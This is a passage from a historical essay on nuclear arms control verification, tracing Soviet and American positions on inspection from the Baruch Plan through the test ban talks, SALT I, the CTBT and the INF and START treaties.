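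The Soviet position on inspection shifted that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The cables Holloway describes for the Wilson Center show Molotov responding to American criticism, with no sign of a new fear of the bomb. The inspection bodies would also have belonged to the Security Council's system, where Moscow had a veto, so agreeing to inspection in principle committed the Soviet Union to very little.

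In the last days of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan went no further. A newspaper account reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* had been much too hopeful in calling the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement.

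### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The evidence is also stronger for some explanations of the failure than for others.

The Soviet bomb programme is the hardest factor to dismiss. Stalin had ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

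Fear of exposure may also help explain the Soviet refusal. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and inspectors would have located mines and plants that American aircraft could then attack. He had some reason to worry, because during the American monopoly generals including Curtis LeMay favoured a preventive war, and American planners struggled to choose targets because they had so little intelligence. The transparency–security trade-off was therefore severe. But this fear is difficult to separate from the Soviet bomb programme, which inspectors would also have exposed. A government determined to build a bomb would have refused much less intrusive inspection as well.

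Because the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, failing to reach an agreement seemed to carry little risk. American officials who expected to stay ahead for many years had little reason to make concessions. Groves claimed in December 1945 that a trust working for the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's uranium output, and he thought the Soviet Union lacked good ore. Secrecy rules had kept Bush, Conant and others who disagreed from challenging him effectively.

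How sincere the American offer was depends on who was making it. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Baruch and his team regarded their version as the most that America could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Coe and Vaynman's remark that Washington sometimes proposed inspections expecting the Soviets to refuse fits this later stage better than it fits the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

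General distrust explains some of the timing. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, and quarrels over Iran and Turkey followed. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who still thought the bomb dangerous, asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks because he had decided that nobody could negotiate with Moscow. But Stalin's crash programme began before these quarrels, so distrust alone is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

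### Would Washington have opened its own plants?

On 20 June, a reporter asked Truman whether he endorsed Baruch's plan. Truman said he did, "including all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library transcript, 1946). Taken literally, this meant letting an international body run the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made explosives for American bombs.

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States would have carried out the Baruch Plan. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans told pollsters that they did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have one. In October only 17% supported control through the Security Council. The government also kept the size of its stockpile from its own war planners. In January 1946 they drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States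 had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. An honest declaration to the Authority would have given Moscow information that American war planners lacked, and would have revealed a shortage of weapons nearly as severe as the one British ministers had wanted to hide in the 1930s. Baruch's plan left the surrender of the bombs until late in the process, and Washington might have withdrawn before then.

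The United States was also offering to open its plants to an organisation it could expect to lead, while asking the Soviet Union to open up to one that the Soviets expected the Americans to lead. America and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American". Even if the United States had kept its promise, that would have been weak evidence that it was willing to admit Soviet inspectors.

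### Great danger and unequal positions

In 1946, fear of the bomb led American officials to propose international ownership of a whole industry, which they would hardly have considered for tanks or aircraft. But it did not settle which side should make the first concession. For the Soviet Union, the surest remedy for the American monopoly was its own bomb, and Stalin did not trust any inspectorate to provide a substitute. The United States wanted to keep its advantage until it was certain that no other country could acquire a bomb. Both positions made sense because each government feared the other more than it feared the weapon.

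Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a symmetrical bargain would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, though they count this among the more distant possibilities. Another condition they list is leaders who looked further ahead and worried more about an arms race, which bears directly on the claim that danger makes intrusive monitoring acceptable. The events of 1946 are strong evidence that one side's alarm is not enough, but weaker evidence about what happens when both governments believe a technology threatens them equally, because Stalin does not seem to have believed this.

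## The nuclear test ban talks and the turn to outside monitoring, 1958–1972

Nikita Khrushchev feared the destructive power of the atomic bomb, though Stalin may not have. By 1961 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and Khrushchev told an American envoy that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). The talks on banning nuclear tests, which ran from 1958 to 1963 and produced a treaty without inspectors, are therefore better evidence of what two frightened governments will accept than the events of 1946.

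The tests themselves were also hazardous. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American explosion in the Pacific in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Fallout drifts across borders, so countries shared this hazard. Governments also feared that a rival would improve its weapons by testing in secret, and the danger from underground tests was mostly of this second kind.

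### Why some tremors needed a visit

A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect outside the testing country, but an underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, much like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out what instruments could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide that an ambiguous tremor needed an on-site inspection.

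Inspectors would have gone to where the tremor started and looked for evidence of an explosion. The United States wanted to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which came to 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union at first wanted an effective veto over each visit. It later dropped that demand, and the two governments argued about the number of visits instead.

| | Washington asked for | Moscow offered |
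|---|---|---|
| **1960 to mid-1961** | About 20, then 12 to 20 | Usually 3 |
| **Late 1961 to autumn 1962** | 12 to 20 | None |
| **December 1962** | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| **Spring 1963** | 7 | 3 |
| **July 1963** | None, with underground tests left out | None |

A misunderstanding made the last stage of the talks harder. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* of December 1962 that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Khrushchev may have thought he had met the American demand and Washington had then raised it.

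In the *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, estimated how the number of inspections would affect the odds of catching a secret Soviet test. He assumed about 25 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union. Seven inspections would then give nearly one chance in four of catching a single test, five would give one in five, and three would give one in nine. A series of tests would be much harder to hide. If five of the 25 tremors were tests and inspectors chose at random, seven inspections would catch at least one test about 84% of the time, and three would do so about 50% of the time. Inspectors would presumably have used seismic records to pick the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds would have been better.

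The two governments also disagreed about what a visit would involve. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of visits first and said the details would then be easy. Kennedy and Macmillan told him in a joint letter that they wanted to settle most of the details first (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in a suspicious year. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six visits, or even five, if the two sides agreed on how inspectors would work. Burr and Montford find no similar flexibility in Moscow.

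### What the visits were for

Kennedy said the only purpose of inspections was to make sure that a suspicious tremor was not a bomb. He promised Khrushchev that he would not let them be used to learn anything else about the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could take any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to the site, as long as inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could examine it freely. Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America.

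But Kennedy would not confine visits to earthquake zones, as Khrushchev wanted, because a tremor where earthquakes are rare would be the most suspicious kind. He admitted that such a place might be next to a secret defence installation. He called this "a real problem" and said only that some arrangement could be worked out.

Khrushchev had some reason to doubt that Americans wanted inspections only to check tremors. Burr and Montford find that President Eisenhower's policy rested partly on the belief that inspection would open Soviet society to what he called "qualified observers". American spy planes also photographed the Soviet Union until its air defences shot one down in May 1960. The incident wrecked a summit meeting where the leaders might have settled the number of inspections.

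Khrushchev told McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, in 1961 that inspection groups roaming the Soviet Union would give the American general staff what it had long sought. A year later, discussing a separate disarmament plan under which inspectors would visit the country zone by zone, he told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that the Soviets had only a limited number of rocket bases and the Americans could easily arrange to inspect them all. In cables printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these talks, Thompson described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles, but thought it "probably more important" that Khrushchev wanted to conceal his relative weakness.

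Khrushchev later confirmed this in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Memoirs can be unreliable about a politician's motives, but Thompson had reached the same conclusion at the time. A top secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, reached it too. The paper said the main Soviet worry was military, because access to Soviet territory might give the Americans more targets and make a first strike against Soviet missiles more effective. A secondary worry, it said, was that inspectors would be an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control.

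Two other Soviet positions suggest that Khrushchev objected more to exposure than to inspectors themselves. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which covered a continent with no Soviet missiles. At the July 1963 meeting where he refused all test inspections, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads within agreed zones, to guard against a surprise attack. He wanted Soviet inspectors in the West in return. When the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no.

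Fear of exposure does not fully explain the dispute over the number of inspections. Macmillan pointed out that once Khrushchev had accepted three, it was hard to argue that a fourth or a seventh would endanger his security. Each extra visit would expose a little more, but Khrushchev had already conceded the principle. The misunderstanding with Dean, or irritation, may explain the rest of the dispute.

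### The effect of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If danger makes inspection more acceptable, the two countries should have been more willing to accept it in the months that followed.

Events after the Cuban missile crisis at first seem to show that fear made leaders more willing to accept inspection. In July 1962, Thompson had predicted that Khrushchev would agree to no more than one or two inspections a year, "and probably none". On 19 December, less than two months after the crisis, Khrushchev sent a letter offering two or three. In the same letter, he described thermonuclear war as a catastrophe to be prevented and wrote that the end of the crisis made it possible to solve the simpler matter of tests. Baker also quotes a retired diplomat who recalled that serious negotiations on nuclear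 weapons began only after Cuba.

However, Khrushchev was returning to an old offer. The Soviet Union had been willing to accept about three inspections until it withdrew the offer in late 1961. The Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, moved him back to three but no further. He may have moved partly because he thought Washington would settle for that number. In January 1963 he told Kennedy that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had accepted it only to reach an agreement.

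The offer no longer stood by 15 July, when Khrushchev told Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham in the Kremlin that he would not allow even one inspection, as Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports. He compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. He was still willing to accept unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory and to sign at once a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which "involved no inspection".

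The three governments signed that ban, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August. It stopped the American, Soviet and British tests that caused most of the fallout but allowed underground tests to continue. Coe and Vaynman's first corollary, that a deal can work without inspectors when outside detection is good enough, fits the three environments the treaty covered.

The crisis probably made both leaders more eager to sign an agreement, but it did not make Khrushchev admit inspectors. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors, out of the ban. This counts against the claim that danger makes intrusive monitoring acceptable.

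Danger may have had more effect on what Washington demanded. The number of inspections it sought fell from at least 12 to seven within months of the crisis. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the United States faced greater risk without a treaty than with one, even if inspection was imperfect. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and worried especially about China. McNamara's reasoning matches Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal needs less detection when its failure would do more harm. But seismographs were also improving, and Macmillan expected them to reduce the number of inspections needed, so fear does not fully explain the lower number.

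### Who decides what is adequate

No instrument could show that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. *The politics of verification* (Gallagher, 1999) follows American arguments over test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton. According to Daley, who applies the episode to AI, Gallagher argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. A standard of "adequate" verification is therefore a political judgement, even when officials present it as a scientific one.

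During the test ban talks, scientists realised that a country might muffle an underground explosion so that it looked smaller from a distance. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice or whether other signs would reveal the test. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and how much a government would lose if it was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle how much risk of cheating to accept.

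Macmillan complained to Kennedy that laymen talked about the technical side while the experts always told them it was "a political problem". He had also noticed that whenever agreement seemed near, somebody found a new scientific theory. He had a point, because after the Geneva conference new American data suggested that the scientists had badly understated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that these data, which held up the talks, turned out to be wrong.

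Some opponents of a test ban had objections that inspection could not address. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the administration that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could achieve or maintain American superiority in nuclear weapons. They also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, an objection that a hundred inspections a year would have answered.

The pattern continued in later talks on limiting underground tests. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article that shares its main title with Gallagher's book, concludes that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties of American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. It argues that adequate verification was feasible, so the main obstacle was the attitude of several American administrations.

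Seismographs in 1963 did have limits. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history from the Johnson administration, records the American view that a significant number of underground events could not be identified from their seismic signals alone. The Soviet Union maintained that national means of detection were sufficient. Khrushchev told Thompson that the Americans had detected an unannounced Soviet underground test, which he took as proof that they could detect anything from outside the country. But detecting one test did not prove that they could detect every test, particularly smaller explosions.

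The treaty supports this reply. The same senators and generals who fought over underground tests said much less about verifying a ban on atmospheric tests, because outside detection clearly worked there. The Chiefs accepted the limited treaty on condition that the United States keep up its own testing and improve its monitoring. If the adequacy of verification had been purely a political matter, opponents could have attacked the limited ban as unverifiable too. But they also had less reason to attack it, because it allowed underground testing to continue. Detection limits seem to have determined which tests people could plausibly argue about. For those tests, Gallagher's account explains the argument better than seismology does.

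### Counting missiles from space

The next major agreements, known as SALT I, avoided inspectors in a similar way. In January 1964 President Johnson had proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles and bombers, but the proposal failed. The two governments signed SALT I in May 1972, and one of its agreements froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Coe and Vaynman compare these two cases to test their theory.

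A freeze on missiles themselves would have required monitoring factories, and Khrushchev's remarks to Thompson in 1962 showed why overhead photographs were not enough. He said his own people had shown him photographs, probably taken from satellites, in which he could see airfields, factories and even parked aircraft, but not what the factories made. Inspectors could have found out, but Soviet officials considered inspecting military activity before any disarmament tantamount to espionage, according to SIPRI. Yet Coe and Vaynman report that at one stage of the freeze discussions the Soviet Union itself proposed inspecting declared missiles and the plants that made them, presumably to catch American cheating.

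SALT I limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Silos are large and take months to dig, so satellites could photograph them during construction. The agreement did not limit missile production or the number of warheads on each missile, both of which were much harder to see from above. Its companion, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, was the first agreement to use the phrase "national technical means" of verification, according to SIPRI. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own launchers from them.

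The military balance had also changed, so better satellites are only part of the explanation. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and an accurate count would have revealed Soviet weakness. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States, 1,618 against 1,054. It had little reason to hide a number that satellites had already exposed and that was no longer embarrassing. It is impossible to tell from one pair of cases whether the satellites or the new balance mattered more, but both reduced what the Soviet Union would lose by being watched. Greater fear is a weaker explanation, since the agreement came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were better.

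### The comprehensive ban since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground, eventually provided for the inspections that Khrushchev had refused. It replaced the proposed annual quota with a vote on each case. Any member may request an inspection of a suspicious event, and if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council approve, inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it may use managed access. Governments signed the treaty after the Cold War, when nuclear war seemed less likely than in 1962, which is the reverse of what we would expect if nations accepted more intrusive monitoring as a technology seemed more dangerous.

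No country has yet undergone an inspection under the treaty, because nobody can demand one until all 44 countries on a special list have ratified it and it takes effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reported in September 2026 that 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that it would hinder modernisation of the American arsenal and that other countries would cheat undetected, much as the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1963.

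The treaty's outside monitoring works without its inspectors. A network of about 300 stations listens for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the network. North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered American tests to begin, but the United States had carried out none by September 2026.

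## The INF and START missile treaties, 1981–2026

SALT I limited missile silos because satellites could photograph them. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that did not need a silo. It carried three warheads up to 5,000 kilometres, far enough to threaten all of western Europe, and its crew could drive the launcher out of its base and hide it. Satellites could find the bases, but they could not count spare missiles in storage or see inside a sealed canister leaving a factory. Frank Carlucci, President Reagan's national security adviser, told reporters in August 1987 that mobile missiles were much harder to verify and that "we don't know how many hidden missiles" the Soviets had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987).

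In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it let each country send inspectors to the other's missile bases. In 1963 Khrushchev had refused to allow even one visit to the site of a tremor, but by 1987 the Soviet Union was offering more inspection than the United States would accept.

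### How the two sides changed places

In November 1981, Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up their longer-range INF missiles. The United States had none in Europe yet, but NATO planned to deploy 572, starting in late 1983. When the first ones arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a secret history since declassified. Talks resumed in March 1985. In December 1986, Soviet negotiators accepted verification in principle but were still reluctant to discuss details, such as how each side would watch the other destroy its missiles.

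On 12 March 1987 the United States proposed a detailed verification plan that included short-notice inspections of "suspect sites", meaning any place in either country where a banned missile might be. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that Washington had delayed the plan to consider complaints from allied governments, particularly West Germany, where Soviet inspectors would visit bases. Time magazine reported that some American hard-liners liked the plan because they expected it to make Moscow reject the whole treaty.

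Moscow at first refused inspections of suspect sites, the most intrusive part of the American plan. The draft treaty it presented on 27 April left them out but included most of the other American measures. It also went further than the American plan in a few places, and would have opened test ranges, training sites, private factories and American bases in other countries to inspection. Two weeks earlier, Gorbachev had offered Secretary of State George Shultz a deeper inspection system than Washington was prepared for, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which has published Soviet and American records of the talks. By August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was proposing extremely strict inspection of missile sites and factories.

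The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal. The April draft does not support this, so full acceptance probably came over the summer, if the Soviets ever put it in treaty language. Either way, American officials had to take seriously the possibility of Soviet acceptance.

Carlucci said on 5 August that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American production plants was dividing the intelligence agencies, and that some officials wanted exemptions. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some allied governments resisted the inspection plan because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington,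 said nobody had thought seriously about what would happen if the Soviets used the same rights in America. In late August, American negotiators in Geneva dropped the demand to inspect any suspect site. The United States made a similar retreat on chemical weapons.

The administration had another explanation. Under the earlier formula, each country would have kept 100 warheads on these missiles, so factories, test flights and trained crews would have remained. On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, and the White House argued that this would leave no working factories or launch sites to inspect. The argument is plausible here because the total ban also ended the production and testing that could have concealed a secret force, although Coe and Vaynman reason that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a limit.

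Gorbachev's concession was probably not the main reason for the retreat. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency history records that officials also weighed Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" against the benefits of inspecting suspect sites. The allies had complained in March, when a total ban was not yet under discussion. The concession made the retreat easier to defend, but the objections at home and among the allies would have been a problem even without it.

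Some conservatives were furious. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that same week that the Soviet record of violations made very strict verification essential. The CIA's deputy director later conceded part of the point in testimony, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, admitting that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden in the Soviet Union.

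So the United States knowingly accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep Soviet inspectors out of American plants. It could accept this risk partly because a few hidden SS-20s would not have mattered much. Carlucci acknowledged that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range SS-25 missiles, which the treaty allowed, at the same targets in Europe.

### What inspectors could do

The treaty created five kinds of inspection.

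| | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | July and August 1988 | Counted missiles and launchers at declared sites and compared them with the lists each side had supplied |
| **Elimination** | 1988 to 1991 | Watched crews burn, blow up, crush, cut or launch the missiles |
| **Close-out** | When a site gave up its missiles | Checked that it had done so |
| **Short-notice** | Up to 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10 | Returned to declared sites to look for missiles |
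| **Portal monitoring** | July 1988 to May 2001 | Watched one factory's exits day and night |

The Pentagon set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to do this work and to escort Soviet inspectors. According to the agency's own history, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, American teams of ten could visit 130 Soviet sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites, including bases in five western European countries. The two countries carried out more than 150 baseline inspections in the first eight weeks.

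Soviet negotiators had first assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles their hosts showed them. They eventually agreed that, at declared sites, inspectors could look into any building or container large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher. Inspectors would name the site only a few hours before they arrived. They could not inspect an undeclared warehouse, even if it held a missile.

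Portal monitoring was originally an American idea, but it was the Soviets who finally proposed it. Washington had decided after July that it no longer needed to watch factories. Then in October, Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25 looked like the first stage of the banned SS-20. They offered to let Americans watch the gates at Votkinsk, where workers had assembled both missiles. Moscow wanted to keep making SS-25s, and without a check like this, each one might have looked like a violation.

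The Americans could watch the exits and patrol the fence at Votkinsk but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They needed a way to tell which missile was inside a sealed canister. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so a measurement accurate to a few centimetres could distinguish them. The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which imaged the canister through the wall of its railcar and showed the length and diameter of its contents. Inspectors could then rule out an SS-20 without examining an SS-25's warhead or guidance system. The Americans could also choose eight canisters a year to be opened.

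CargoScan was late, and opponents of arms control such as Senator Jesse Helms used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015). CargoScan also caused the most serious quarrel of the inspections. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the images on magnetic tape. The objection to storage suggests that they worried about what the Americans might learn from the images later. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. It sat under American observation until 9 March, when plant officials removed it, and two more missiles left unscanned the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on new procedures, and the machine was working by the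 end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

The Soviets monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles, until June 1987. It was the only American defence plant that the Soviets ever monitored continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Hercules, the company that ran the plant, was still making other rocket motors there, so 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Americans put a nine-foot double fence around the plant's 185 acres and built a single road for any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray machine.

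Both hosts limited what inspectors could see away from the gate. General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, said escorts would accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The director of the FBI, which had opposed broader inspections, chose the inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. A nurse on the American team at Votkinsk wrote that thirty people lived on about two and a half acres and could leave only under escort, after asking a day in advance.

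INF inspections ended in May 2001 after 1,391 visits, 851 American and 540 Soviet or Russian, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The inspection agency's director counted more than 600 visits in the first 35 months, so nearly half took place while the two sides were still destroying missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### Why Moscow agreed

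Fear of American missiles partly explains the treaty. The Pershing II could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The National Security Archive finds that the Soviet leadership considered missiles like it the most threatening of all, and that the Soviet military supported the ban for this reason. The danger was also growing, as the United States had 102 missiles of the banned types operational in Europe at the end of 1984 and was still adding more. On this evidence, a more dangerous technology made Moscow more willing to bargain.

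But fear explains the ban better than it explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in 1983, when the Pershings arrived and relations were at their worst. It offered access only after Gorbachev had come to power and begun meeting Reagan, and its offers covered much more than the missiles it feared. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* describes the Stockholm Document of September 1986, in which the Soviet Union and 34 other states accepted challenge inspections of large military exercises, with no right of refusal. Each state had to admit only a few such inspections, and only five took place in 1987, but Moscow had accepted the principle of mandatory inspection before it settled anything about missile inspections.

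Another fright, the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor in April 1986, may have contributed. It happened less than five months before the Stockholm agreement, and Gorbachev later spoke of it as a lesson in what a nuclear war would do. Of all the possible causes, Chernobyl comes closest to a shared hazard. Its influence is hard to judge because Gorbachev was already moving towards greater openness.

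Records from early 1987 show that Soviet leaders were thinking mostly about political opportunity. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to separate the missile talks from the dispute over American missile defences. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He also wanted to reassure Europeans, because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing. The National Security Archive notes with some surprise that he did not base his case on Soviet security. The Politburo adopted the idea the next day. Its decision did not cover inspection, but the Soviet offer of intrusive inspection in April served the same purpose by removing Washington's best reason to refuse an agreement.

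Economic strain probably played a background role, since the Soviet economy was failing and the arms race was expensive. But this explains why Moscow wanted fewer missiles better than it explains why Moscow admitted inspectors, and the archive's summaries of the Yakovlev memo and the Politburo sessions do not mention cost. Better inspection design came too late to explain the change. The arrangement at Votkinsk, with its closed plant and X-ray machine, dates from the autumn of 1987, six months after Gorbachev's offer. It helped the two sides carry out inspections that Moscow was already willing to accept.

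The remaining explanation is the change in attitudes to secrecy, which Egel and Vaynman place in the mid-1980s. It explains both the timing and the range of Moscow's offers. On the day of the signing, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Soviet military chief, offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber as part of a future treaty on long-range weapons. The American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." Fear of Pershing missiles alone would have given Moscow no reason to make this offer.

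American officials were more unsure than reassured. Carlucci thought Gorbachev's openness might be a trick to "move us toward complacency" and recommended waiting to see. In November 1987 Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, predicted that the reforms would be a breathing space before another Soviet military build-up. This fits Vaynman's argument that enemies accept intensive monitoring when they become less certain of each other's intentions. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, regarded the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust, so the inspections may have been both a cause and a result of better relations.

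### START I and New START

START I extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, when their relations were better than at any time since the Second World War. New START replaced it in 2011.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| **Main limit for each side** | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | 1,550 deployed warheads |
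| **Visits** | Twelve kinds, at bases, factories and storage sites | 18 a year |
| **Factory exits** | Two former Soviet sites and one American | None |
| **Inspectors at work** | 1995–2009 | 2011–2020 |

START I set out portal monitoring in minute detail. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment each side could install, beginning with television cameras at the gate. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk and, according to DTRA, gained a second monitoring site in the former Soviet Union. Both treaties counted bombers by formula instead of doing what Akhromeev had suggested.

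New START allowed up to eighteen inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and up to eight at places that held other weapons and launchers. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The treaty dropped portal monitoring. Only Russia had much to expose, because it was still building mobile missiles at Votkinsk while the United States made none.

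Access therefore narrowed while each country feared the other less, which somewhat supports the idea that fear drives what states demand to see. If the United States had worried about secret Russian missile production, it would presumably have fought harder to keep its inspectors at the factory gate.

### What happened when the danger returned

The INF Treaty failed first. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspectors might have helped resolve the dispute, but their right to inspect had lapsed in 2001 and nobody had restored it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

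Both countries stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to Ritter (2022), a former inspector at Votkinsk, Russia formally suspended inspections that summer when President Biden called for new arms control talks, complaining that Washington wanted access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. The United States later stopped sharing its own data in response.

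In the speech announcing the suspension, Putin said that the West had helped Ukraine attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers and now wanted to inspect them. Ukrainian drones had struck a bomber base at Engels in December 2022. Whether or not the West helped, this was an unusually direct case of the trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector's report on which aircraft stood where would have been more useful to Russia's enemies during the war than before it.

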